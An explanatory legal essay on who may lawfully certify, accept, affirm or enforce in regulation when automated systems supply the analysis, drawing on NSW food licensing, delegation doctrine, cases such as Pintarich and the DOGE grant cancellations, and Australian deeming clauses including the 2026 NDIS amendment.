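# Who may certify, accept, affirm or enforce when an automated system supplies the analysis

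## The four acts and the three kinds of actor

Regulators decide whether a business may operate, whether a product meets a standard and whether a breach deserves a penalty. Most of the work behind such a decision is preparation, in which officials and auditors collect documents and measurements, compare them with the rules and write up the result. Software now does part of this preparation. Some of it follows fixed rules written by a programmer, some uses machine learning to learn patterns from past examples, and some uses language models, which can summarise a file or draft a report. The legal question is mostly the same for all of these. Somebody must hold the *decision right*, the recognised power to take a particular decision, and holding it is different from preparing the decision.

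Regulating a business involves four main kinds of formal act. Someone certifies that the business meets set requirements, someone accepts the remaining risk, the business affirms its own compliance, and the state enforces the rules against it.

### One food plant, from photograph to order

Suppose a plant in New South Wales, Australia, washes and packs lettuce and delivers it in its own refrigerated truck. From 12 February 2026, it has to apply for a licence from the state's food regulator, the NSW Food Authority, according to Food Processing's *New laws for leafy-green growers and post-harvest processors in NSW*.

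An on-site inspection of the truck takes around six weeks to finalise, so the NSW Food Authority offers a quicker route, described in *The use of artificial intelligence for compliance assessment*. The chain begins when the applicant uploads evidence, in this case photographs of the registration plate, the seals, the internal surfaces, the refrigeration unit and a storage temperature below 5°C. A machine-learning tool assesses whether the photographs demonstrate compliance with food safety regulations. Its output is *analysis*, which covers whatever software supplies: extracted facts, scores, flags, summaries, draft findings or recommendations.

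An officer reviews that output and reaches a *finding*, a conclusion that the truck does or does not meet the requirement. This does not yet change anyone's legal position. A person with the power to decide then makes the *determination*, settling the outcome based on the findings and the rest of the application. The NSW Food Authority grants or refuses the licence under section 35 of the state's Food Regulation 2025. The legal act is the grant, which gives the plant its permission.

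One officer may take several of these steps at one screen, and everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish them. The Authority uses "determine" for what the tool does with the photographs and "determination" for what the officer does afterwards. But it distinguishes their effects, stating that the AI "does not 'pass' or 'fail' an application". Applicants may also opt out and wait for the inspector.

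Once the plant is running, an audit starts the chain again. Under New South Wales' *Food Act 2003 No 43*, a food safety auditor reports in writing to the enforcement agency within 21 days, or within 24 hours of noticing a contravention that puts food safety at imminent and serious risk. The report must give the auditor's opinion on whether the business complies and, if not, which requirements it is contravening and how. That opinion is a finding, and the auditor cannot serve a prohibition order based on it. Within the NSW Food Authority, the *Food Instrument of Delegation 2025* lets certain senior executives, clerks of grade 11 or 12 and food safety officers of grade 6 serve one.

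Software can be used at almost any point in this chain. It can rank plants for inspection, read a temperature log, compare a photograph with a standard, draft the audit report or check a penalty notice for mistakes. It can make the determination only where legislation provides for that.

### What each act changes

Four questions separate the acts from one another.

| Act | Who acts? | On whose behalf? | What changes in law? | Who answers if it was wrong? |
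|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certify** | An authorised body, or an official with power to issue certificates | The certifying body, or the state for a government certificate | A formal statement now exists that a product, system or organisation meets set requirements; its legal weight depends on the scheme | The certifier for the statement; the firm, still, for its product |
| **Accept** | An executive or official with authority over the operation | The organisation that will operate or use the thing | Use or operation may go ahead, and the organisation takes responsibility for the risk that remains | The accepting organisation and, within it, the person who accepted |
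| **Affirm** | A person with authority to sign for the firm | The regulated firm | The firm has formally declared that it complies and continues to comply | The firm and, under some laws, the signatory |
| **Enforce** | An official with statutory power | The state | The firm owes money, must stop an activity or loses a permission | The agency, through review, appeal and sometimes compensation |

A licence does not fit neatly into any row, because it gives permission but, like a certificate, also requires the regulator to be satisfied first that set requirements are met. Australia's *Export Control Act 2020* provides for something similar, the registration of establishments that prepare goods for export. The Secretary, the official at the head of the agriculture department, may register an establishment only if satisfied, among other things, that its occupier is a "fit and proper person" and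 that its construction and equipment suit the work.

Certification and acceptance are easy to confuse, since a certificate often makes a manager comfortable about going ahead. Suppose the farm that supplies the lettuce holds a certificate from Freshcare, one of the private food safety schemes that the Food Authority recognises as meeting the national standards. The certificate records that the farm met the scheme's requirements, but it does not make the certifier bear the risk that next month's irrigation water carries bacteria. The grower who keeps selling has accepted that risk, even if nobody recorded the acceptance.

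A business that buys a compliance tool also keeps the risk. The Science Council, which advises Britain's Food Standards Agency, wants suppliers of AI tools to be accountable for the quality, transparency and robustness of their systems, but holds that ultimate legal responsibility for compliance "cannot shift" from the food business. The supplier's contract may require it to provide a working product, but the food business is still responsible to the public for the safety of its food.

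An affirmation is the firm's own statement, and a regulator that receives one has not vouched for it. In Australia, an exporter can apply through a government computer program for a certificate that its goods meet the importing country's requirements. The government is responsible for the certificate, but the exporter is responsible for the data in the application. Under the Department of Agriculture, Water and the Environment's *Export Control (Miscellaneous) Rules 2021*, anyone who enters information must be satisfied on reasonable grounds that it is true and correct. A false or misleading statement can bring a criminal charge or a civil penalty. This duty is narrower than a full affirmation because it covers the data in one application, not the firm's continuing compliance.

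Enforcement needs more than an accurate finding of breach. Under the *Export Control Act 2020*, as it stood in December 2021, the Secretary "may" suspend a property's accreditation if the Secretary reasonably believes that its manager has contravened a condition, but does not have to. Except in serious and urgent cases, the Secretary must first set out the grounds in writing and give the manager 14 days to show why the suspension should not go ahead. Even if software detected every contravention without error, the Secretary would still have to decide whether to suspend.

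### Who does the work and who holds the power

Three kinds of actor supply most of the material for these acts. *Software* supplies analysis. A *qualified reviewer* is a person with the required competence who examines evidence or analysis. An *authorised organisation* is a body outside the regulator that is approved or accredited to assess or certify. Examples include the laboratories that the NSW Food Authority approves to analyse food samples and the training organisations it approves to issue certificates to food safety supervisors.

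None of these roles makes its holder the *authorised decision-maker*, the person or office with the right to decide under law or a valid delegation. A reviewer may also be the decision-maker, but needs separate authority for that role. An authorised organisation likewise has only the powers its approval covers. For example, approval to test lettuce does not allow a laboratory to license the plant that packed it.

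Much confusion comes from treating four different things as one.

*Competence* is the ability to judge the matter well. The NSW Food Authority trains its authorised officers intensively, and many hold degrees in science, health or food safety. Under the *Export Control Act 2020*, the Secretary may approve an auditor only if satisfied that the person meets set training and qualification requirements, or will meet them before conducting any audit.

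*Power* is the legal capacity to make the decision, and it is assigned on a different basis. The NSW delegations assign it by job grade. A clerk of grade 9 or 10 may grant, suspend or cancel a food licence. A food safety officer below grade 6 may know far more than that clerk about washing lettuce but cannot decide the application under the instrument. The clerk, however, cannot serve a prohibition order. Power can also be partial. The NSW auditor cannot close a plant but may change how often it is audited, within the range for its risk class.

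*Responsibility* is the duty to account for the decision and to correct it if it is wrong. When the export program issues a certificate, the law treats the decision as the Secretary's. The Secretary must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program's decisions are correct, and may substitute a new decision for an incorrect one. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation likewise tells regulators, in *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), that accountability stays with the legally authorised decision-makers and does not pass to the tool or its vendor.

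*Liability* is exposure to a lawsuit or a penalty, and it does not always fall on the person responsible. The 2021 text of the *Export Control Act 2020* bars civil proceedings against the Commonwealth, the Minister, the Secretary, authorised officers and departmental staff over things they did in good faith under the Act. An exporter who loses a sale because of an honest official error can therefore ask for a correction but will generally get no damages. Approved auditors from outside government are not on that list. They may be protected when they supply information at an official's request, but not simply because they are auditors. So an auditor with little power to decide may face a lawsuit, while the Secretary, who has the power and the responsibility, is protected from one.

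A qualified reviewer may therefore be competent to assess an analysis without having the power to act on it. Adding such a reviewer to an automated process can greatly improve the analysis, but it does not determine who is entitled to act on the result.

### Five uses of an automated system

Software can play a larger or smaller part in a decision. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, gives five examples in its *Instructor Guidance Note* on automated decision making, updated in March 2026. A system can make an administrative decision, recommend one, support the decision-maker during the process, generate a summary or preliminary assessment, or automate part of the fact-finding.

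The export certificate is a case of *making*. The program may issue a certificate for "non-prescribed goods", which are goods that the export rules have not singled out for special conditions. The Department of Agriculture, Water and the Environment justified this in its *Explanatory Statement, Export Control (Miscellaneous) Rules 2021* on the ground that the decision rests on objective criteria and requires no weighing of discretionary factors. It added that a program works outside business hours and decides more consistently. A human decision-maker must make any refusal. Automating the lettuce plant's licence would be harder to justify, because OPC lists granting a licence as a typical example of a decision that involves judgement.

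The NSW Food Authority's planned AI tool is an example of *recommending* in enforcement. The Authority publishes food businesses' penalty notices on a "Name and Shame" website after staff check each one. According to IDM's *Name and Shame Seeks AI Assistant*, staff assessed 1,178 notices in the 2024/25 financial year and estimated that 40 per cent contained errors or gaps. The Authority sought bids, closing on 9 February 2026, for an AI tool to sort the notices into those it cannot publish, those that lack information and those that are ready to publish. The penalties have already been issued by this stage, so the tool's recommendations would concern their publication.

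The same project would involve *fact-finding*. Before anyone can recommend publication, someone has to read the scanned notice, which may be handwritten, and check that the legal entity, the offence code and the amount of the fine agree. This check is close to data matching, OPC's example of automated fact-finding. The five uses describe what a system does at a given step, and one product can serve several of them.

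The truck photographs are an example of *summarising*, or more exactly of the preliminary assessment that OPC puts in the same category. The tool assesses the images, and an officer then works from the result.

An example of *supporting* is a machine-learning model that Britain's Food Standards Agency built to predict the hygiene ratings of food businesses, so that local authorities could send inspectors first to the places most likely to break the rules. In *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme AI*, the agency ruled out using a predicted rating in place of one from a formal inspection. The model stayed a proof of concept because the agency decided against live use, as it explained in *Developing an AI based proof of concept*.

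Making is the only one of the five that openly moves the decision from a person to a program, so OPC requires express legislative authority for a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation. The other four leave a person in place but can still move the decision in practice. Ranking businesses for inspection is the clearest case. A restaurant near the bottom of the list may get no visit for a long time, and without a visit there is no finding or order to appeal. OPC counts the choice to start an investigation as a matter of judgement. The Food Standards Agency advised against setting inspection priorities from its own model's predicted rating alone, to avoid automated decision making.

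Habit can have the same effect as a ranking. The Ministry for Regulation warns that decisions can drift toward automation without anyone consciously choosing it, and that reviewers who grow used to a system's output may begin to accept it without adequate scrutiny. It calls this *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. With the truck photographs, that other evidence may be missing. An inspector on site can open a door or smell the compartment, but an officer at a screen has the applicant's photographs and the tool's assessment of them, and must decide whether to ask for more.

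## Why software holds no public power by default

When a legislature gives a power to a particular person or office, that person or office has to exercise it and may not pass it on without permission. Lawyers often state the rule in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, told British government lawyers in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that the rule keeps responsibility in one place, and warned that a designated decision-maker who lets somebody else decide may also shed the accountability that came with the power.

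In Canada, according to Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, the presumption against delegating a power applies only where the task involves significant discretion or independent judgement. A regulator can therefore leave routine work, such as sorting mail, to almost anyone or to software.

### Delegates and ministers' officials

The clearest exception is express delegation, where a statute allows the holder of a power to transfer its exercise and the holder does so in writing. For example, the NSW Food Authority lets clerks of a certain grade grant food licences.

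British government depends on another exception, the *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 Court of Appeal case about a wartime order requisitioning a factory. The principle allows officials to exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name without written delegation. The barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building (2020) gives two reasons for this. Ministers' functions are so "multifarious" that no minister could attend to them all personally, and the minister remains responsible for what the officials do.

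The principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020) the UK Supreme Court held that a minister had to make a certain kind of detention order personally. The court considered the framework of the legislation, its language and the importance of the subject. On the last factor, UKSC Blog explains that the graver the consequences of a power, the more likely Parliament meant the minister to use it personally. According to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament’s reversal of the Supreme Court’s judgment in R v Adams*, Parliament passed two sections in 2023 to reverse the ruling retrospectively.

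Sales thinks nobody can assume that either exception covers a program. A statute that lets a minister delegate to another person does not necessarily permit delegation to a machine, and the authority that *Carltona* extends to officials does not automatically extend to their software. Legislators wrote most of the statutes now in force without automation in mind. A public body therefore has to ask first whether it has the power to use software to make the decision.

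The argument from volume favours software, which can handle far more cases than any body of officials. But the reasoning in *Carltona* also depends on a responsible official in the minister's department who considers the matter and acts under the minister's authority. If a program issues a refusal overnight, nobody has acted as the minister in that case, though the minister can still answer for the program.

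This difficulty comes partly from legal history. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), the same judge describes how English courts came to control government by reviewing the acts of individual officials, without treating the state as a single legal actor. Many civil-law countries instead attribute an act to the "organ", the public body itself. Bello y Villarino suggests in *A Tale of Two Automated States* that this could ease the move to automation, because the organ answers for its outputs whoever or whatever produced them.

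The Law Commission of England and Wales has begun a project on whether public bodies need new legislation for automated decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. The Commission said the issue could reasonably be called the most significant current challenge in public law. New Zealand's government asked for a similar review in April 2026.

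### The tax letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court of Australia, is the leading case on whether a computer's output can be an official's decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation held the power to do this and had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner, who had authorised Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

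Pintarich told Celantano by telephone that he would have to borrow, and asked for written terms to take to his bank. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that he wanted the tax paid in full while the office considered the interest. He then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter and sent it from another location, and Celantano never read it. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, contained an agreement to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that was "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". The bank relied on the letter in making the loan, and Pintarich paid on the due date.

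The tax office then continued to consider the interest, and in May 2015 it refused to cancel most of it and demanded A$344,604.90. It later told Pintarich that the letter had been "issued in error", and in 2016 it granted a partial reduction. He went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest by sending the letter, so it could not decide the matter again.

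He lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest. He even believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel more than A$75,000.

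Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Pintarich would have won under that test. Kerr compared Celantano to an officer who dictates one letter, receives a different one from the typist and signs it unread. If an agency could disown such a letter because of what its officer had been thinking, people could not safely rely on official correspondence. Kerr added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when programs already make decisions without human thought.

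The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such mix-ups would be rare. Kerr doubted this, and his doubt looks better founded now. Celantano's system only filled in a template that somebody at the tax office had presumably approved. A language model can write each letter afresh, so an officer who doesn't read the draft may send a sentence that nobody has approved.

Proof is also a problem. The majority said that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion, but the agency holds that evidence and the recipient has only the letter. Pintarich had borrowed money because of his letter, and he was left with the remaining interest and the costs of the appeal. He might have done better by arguing that the letter formed a contract, or that the tax office was estopped, meaning barred from going back on a statement he had relied on. The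 judges raised these possibilities at the appeal hearing but refused to let him argue them because he had not done so at trial. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

The reasoning could also work against an agency. If a program sends a firm a penalty notice that no official has considered, the firm can argue that nobody decided to penalise it. However, the majority acknowledged that their test might not suit every legal issue, and a legislature can override it with a deeming clause, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder.

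### Outsiders, advisers and rubber stamps

Regulators buy much of their software, which raises the question of how much of a decision an agency may hand to an outsider. The D.C. Circuit gave a fairly clear answer for American law in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls that the earlier law was "a confusing mess" to a young law clerk, and credits the opinion with giving it order.

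Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of the established telephone companies' networks must be open to competitors. One test was whether a competitor would be "impaired" without access. The FCC made a provisional national finding of impairment for one type of equipment and left it to state regulators to find exceptions, market by market. The court struck this down. It held that an agency may presumptively hand a decision to its own subordinates, but may hand one to outsiders, whether private companies or state governments, only with affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it.

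The court's main reason was accountability. Responsibility clearly stays with the agency when a subordinate decides, but the public may not know whom to blame when an outsider does. Outsiders may also pursue their own aims, a risk the court called "policy drift".

Outsiders may still contribute as long as the agency makes the final decision. They can gather facts, as in a case the court cited where a federal agency hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centres but decided for itself whether to certify them. They can also give advice. And an agency can make its own approval depend on somebody else's if the connection is reasonable. For example, the managers of a national seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town.

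The FCC described the state regulators' role as fact-finding, but the court disagreed. The states had almost unlimited freedom to define the markets, and they applied the general standard of impairment to each one. A company that objected could ask the FCC for a ruling, with no assurance of when, or whether, it would get one. The court warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions under the guise of taking advice, and that a vague claim to final authority does not make an unlawful arrangement lawful.

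The case did not involve software, so the ruling applies to a vendor's model only by analogy. Suppose a food regulator buys a model that examines photographs of refrigerated trucks. If the model reads 4°C off a thermometer, it supplies a fact. If it classifies the door seals as "acceptable", it applies a standard to a particular case, as the state regulators did. The regulator can still treat that classification as advice, but an officer must be able to disagree with it and must actually make the decision.

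Some of the judgement may also be built into the product before any truck arrives, because somebody had to choose how much wear makes a seal unacceptable. If the vendor chose that threshold and the regulator can neither see nor change it, the vendor has settled part of the legal standard for every applicant. The regulator can reduce the problem by setting the threshold itself. Building the model in-house removes the outside vendor, but the regulator still can't delegate to the model as it could to a subordinate officer.

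A May 2026 ruling concerned the use of ChatGPT to cancel federal grants. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal body that funds scholarship and culture. They asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that they adopted the answers wholesale as the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. The endowment's acting chairman did not think that one of them, for an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, was DEI-related or wasteful, but DOGE overruled him, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

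Judge Colleen McMahon found that the grant cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, she also found that DOGE, rather than the chairman or anyone else at the endowment, had cancelled the grants, and that it had no statutory authority to do so. DOGE would have lacked that authority even if it had not used a chatbot. The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's output, but DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, and McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument".

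Two differences account for the apparent conflict with *Pintarich*, where an agency was not bound by its computer's output. The DOGE staff wanted the classifications and acted on them, whereas Celantano never knew what was in his letter. The court in *Pintarich* also had to decide whether an official had used a power, while the court in the DOGE case had to decide whether the government was answerable for its conduct. Taken together, the rulings mean that a program has no power to decide and cannot be held responsible.

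Canadian law points the same way. The Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's rejection of a claim for about C$1.2 million after the claimants' lawyers found that the reasons, which the arbitrator had used AI to draft, cited four decisions that did not exist. As Mondaq reports, the court accepted AI for research and administrative help but relied on the *delegatus* rule to hold that an adjudicator cannot delegate drafting the decision. This rule is stricter than the American one because it would bar even an arbitrator who reached a conclusion alone from having a model write it up. The stricter rule makes more sense if adjudicators test their conclusions by writing the reasons.

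### Fettering

The person authorised to make a decision can sign it and still act unlawfully by *fettering* their discretion, which means giving it up by applying a fixed rule or a system's output without considering the case.

Suppose a regulator "may" suspend a food plant's licence, and the regulator's software scores each plant out of 100. A manager at the regulator decides to suspend every plant that scores below 50. One plant scores 45 because its electronic thermometer failed for a week, but its staff kept a careful handwritten log showing safe temperatures throughout. If the manager refuses to look at the log because the score is below 50, the manager has fettered the discretion. A policy of normally suspending such plants would be lawful, provided the manager was willing to listen to any plant operator with something new to say.

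Sales suggests that this doctrine may limit software to assisting with discretionary decisions, such as by flagging issues for a person to examine. Yet public bodies also have a duty to be consistent, and British courts have held that in some circumstances a person is entitled to a decision under the body's published policy. Software can apply a policy more consistently than a large staff can. The manager's mistake in the example is refusing to consider the exception, which would be just as wrong with a paper checklist.

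When an official signs what a machine recommends, much of the legal control comes from doctrines like this. Since February 2026, UK data protection law has required specific safeguards, including a right to human intervention, for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result.

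A government can avoid the fettering problem by writing the fixed rule into legislation, because the official then has no discretion to give up. Courts may still object on other grounds. Britain's rules for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, counted wages by the date of payment because that suited automated calculation. When a payday fell on a weekend, some claimants appeared to earn two salaries in one month and lost much of their benefit. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this was irrational. In January 2025 South Africa's High Court struck down regulations authorising automated bank and database checks for a poverty grant. Officials had in many cases treated the system's result as final. The government appealed, according to Down To Earth's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*.

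### The case that existing law can cope

Some scholars think that administrative law can accommodate far more automation than these cases suggest. The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies' use of machine learning can fit within existing doctrine. The rulings above give that view some support. The D.C. Circuit allowed agencies to get outside facts and advice, and Sales sees little difficulty where AI helps an active human decision-maker. The rule against fettering allows policies, so it can also allow a model that applies one.

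Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks what administrative law can teach people who want to hand decisions about governing AI to AI systems. Legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from the legislature's purpose. They manage the risk by limiting the power they hand over and stating a principle to guide its use. Courts often cannot judge whether a technical decision was correct, so they check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo proposes similar controls for AI. For example, a model might work out the threshold at which a company must test a system for danger, but an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

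The comparison is useful for designing controls, but it is of limited help to an agency. Congress can delegate because it holds the legislative power and can attach conditions when it creates an agency. An agency that wants to pass its own decisions to a model is in the FCC's position. It needs to show that somebody allowed it to do so, even if its safeguards are good. Caputo presents the framework as preliminary, and it may be most useful as advice to legislatures.

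### Would a better machine change the answer?

People who want to reserve decisions for humans usually give two reasons. Machines judge worse, and only people can answer for what they decide.

The first reason has support. Sales doubts that AI is well suited, "certainly at the moment", to evaluative questions such as whether a person is of good character, and notes that someone may always have a relevant circumstance that nobody trained the system to handle. The Universal Credit rules show the harm that a crude program can do, but they also show how the argument weakens as software improves. The government wanted a simple rule because its software needed simple inputs, and a system that could identify which month a salary belonged to would have removed much of the reason for the rule.

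Human officials are imperfect too. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. Bello y Villarino asks whether a system should have to beat the average official, the best officials, or the lowest error rate anyone can achieve before it replaces officials. Regulators can choose a standard and test systems against it, task by task. Some models will pass, and more will as they improve. An argument from competence therefore has to be made again for each new system, and it will sometimes fail.

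Passing would not give the model any power, just as expertise does not give the food safety officer the clerk's power to grant a licence.

Accountability is harder to achieve by improving the model. Part of accountability is explaining decisions, and machines may become much better at this. Caputo expects that research into how AI systems work could eventually show more about their reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. But accountability also means facing consequences and putting things right. A program cannot lose office as a minister can, or pay compensation as an agency can after losing a lawsuit. Even if a model makes one mistake in 10,000 cases where its predecessor made one in 100, each person wronged still needs somebody to complain to who can change the result.

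This second reason requires only that an identifiable person or body answer for the result and be able to correct it, not that a person think about every case. A legislature can arrange that in advance, as Australia's did when it made the Secretary answerable for the export program's certificates. The agriculture department could not have given its program the power to issue those certificates just by buying better software.

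## Statutes that let a computer make the decision

A legislature can give the output of an agency's software the same legal effect as an official's decision, although the agency itself cannot give the software the right to make decisions. Australia's Parliament has done this often. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, reports 46 such provisions in Australian Acts as of 2024. The usual device is a deeming clause.

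Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* lets the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the social security law. The programs stay under the Secretary's control, and a decision by a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

Section 6A avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, where the court found no decision because no official had reached a conclusion. If a program cuts somebody's payment, the law treats the Secretary as having cut it, so the person has a decision to appeal against. The section covers any decision the Secretary may make under the social security law, from checking a date of birth to judging whether somebody had a good excuse.

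### The parts of a deeming clause

Brennan and colleagues complain that Parliament added these provisions ad hoc, without consistent safeguards. OPC gave agencies a more consistent pattern to follow in the November 2025 version of its guidance note.

OPC expected the person who may arrange for the program to be someone senior, such as a minister, a secretary or a chief executive, and noted that Acts often forbid that person to delegate the power. Somebody else may control the system, so a minister might arrange for a program that a secretary runs. The person who makes the arrangement usually has to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program makes only decisions a human could validly make, and has to report on how it operates.

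The Act then lists the provisions under which the program may act. OPC told agencies to explain to Parliament why automation suited those decisions. It also warned that the parliamentary committees that scrutinise bills generally expect the list to be in the Act itself, so an agency had to justify leaving any part of it to a later instrument.

The deeming clause itself makes the computer's output the decision of a specified decision-maker. OPC says this must be a natural person, whom the Act names by position or title, but its list of usual choices includes an agency that is a legal entity in its own right. The right choice depends on who already holds the power under the Act.

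OPC also expected a power of *substitution*, which is a form of override. The office-holder who arranged for the program can replace its decision if that decision is not "the correct or preferable one". In Australian administrative law, where this phrase is standard, a decision is correct if it is the only one the law allows, and preferable if it is the best of several lawful ones. OPC asked agencies to consider whether to set a time limit for substitution, and whether to require the office-holder to consider using the power when an applicant asks, since otherwise it helps only the people whose cases the office-holder chooses to look at.

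The last element is notice. OPC described it as good practice for a statute to require whoever controls the system to tell each person that a program made the decision. It also recommended publishing which decisions the program may make, what the agency has done to keep those decisions valid, and how the agency checks and maintains the system. A person who knows that a program refused their claim can ask which data it used and whether any fault has also affected other people.

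In March 2026 OPC replaced this note with a shorter one. The new note still requires a named human and raises the question of how substitution fits with ordinary appeals. But OPC cut its guidance on who should arrange for the program, whether that person may delegate, what notice people should get and when somebody may substitute a decision. It also cut the suggestion that agencies consider not giving some functions to programs. Agencies must now consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a bill that needs such a provision, and can ask the Department what the current safeguards are.

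The government may therefore expect as much of agencies as before. But the drafting office's current note no longer includes the government's standard, so the public can't use the note to check a new bill against it.

### Limits on what a program may decide

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no room for evaluative judgement. German law treats discretion and evaluative judgement as separate concepts. A food regulator that "may" suspend a licence has discretion about what to do, while an examiner who grades an essay has room for judgement about whether it meets the standard. Under Section 24, an authority that uses automatic systems must still consider facts a person raises that matter to the case and that the automatic procedure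 would not pick up.

Under Finland's rules, which took effect in 2023, whether a decision may be automated depends more on the case than on the wording of the power. An authority may automate a matter if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already done that consideration. Software can therefore handle easy cases under a provision that sometimes calls for judgement, but the authority must be able to predict which cases will be easy. In Germany, the legislature largely settles whether a decision may be automated when it drafts the power.

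For some visitor visas, Canada's immigration department lets software approve the eligibility part of an application, but the software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. Officers handle the applications that the software does not approve, and they still check the rest for other grounds for refusal, such as security. Australia's export program likewise leaves refusals to a person.

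Brennan and colleagues would write a version of this limit into Australian law, generally forbidding programs to exercise discretion except where doing so is for the "clear and unambiguous benefit" of the affected person. The limit is attractive because a mistaken approval rarely hurts the applicant. However, it suits benefits and visas better than safety regulation, because wrongly licensing a food plant can harm its customers. Sorting can also leave people worse off without refusing them anything, if applicants the program passes over wait months for an officer.

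A legislature can also exclude a whole function from automated decision-making, such as the review of earlier decisions, the example in OPC's November 2025 note. A person who appeals a program's refusal gains little if the same program decides the appeal using the same data and rules.

### Australia moves past the no-discretion limit

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disability. It had 774,456 participants at the end of March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). In August 2026 Parliament changed the law so that computer programs can make "evaluative determinations" for the scheme. The term covers "a discretion being exercised", "an evaluative judgement being made" and "a state of mind being formed". German law does not allow the first two to be fully automated.

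The government introduced the bill in May. Parliament passed it on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), Act No. 66 of 2026, as in force. The provisions on automation were due to start on 27 August, the seventh day after signature.

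The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which the government issued after the lower house amended the bill in July, explains those provisions. The upper house made further changes in August, but none of those listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation. The provisions have all the usual parts of a deeming clause.

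| Question | Answer in the NDIS amendment |
|---|---|
| Who may arrange for the program? | The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme, in writing and without power to delegate |
| Which provisions may it act under? | Four that the amendment lists, on the content of plans, payments, claims and maximum prices, plus any that the minister adds |
| Whose action is the output? | The chief executive's, "for all purposes" |
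| Who may substitute another action? | Only the chief executive, who may backdate the new action as far as the program's original one |
| What notice is due? | If the law already requires a notice of the action, the notice must state that a program took it |

The main safeguard is the *standard operating procedure instrument*. Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must use this instrument to set out circumstances in which the determination "must always be made" in a particular way. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. For example, the instrument might list four circumstances that each require a yes and four that each require a no. A case that fits neither list goes to a person.

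The government's example is a claim for a cheap piece of assistive technology. A program could approve it if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on a list of approved items and fits the participant's existing plan. If the claim fails any of those tests, a person decides. In this example, the chief executive has done the weighing in advance for a whole class of claims, and the program only checks whether each claim passes the tests.

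Many laws allow an official to act only if "satisfied" of something. A bare deeming clause can treat the program's refusal as the official's, but it is less clear that the official was ever satisfied of anything. The NDIS amendment also addresses this difficulty, because the chief executive has at least formed a view about the type of case, if not about the person in it.

### The government's reasons

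The government's main argument for the amendment is the number of claims the agency handles. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, many of them with software, and could not do so by hand. The amendment gives the agency express authority for work that its computers already support.

The government also has a good reason for including states of mind. Under the scheme's Act, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that the right person made it, in the right form and on time. Being "satisfied" is a state of mind, but a program can check a date as well as an official can. A law that barred programs from applying any provision containing that word would exclude a lot of simple work from automation just because of Parliament's wording.

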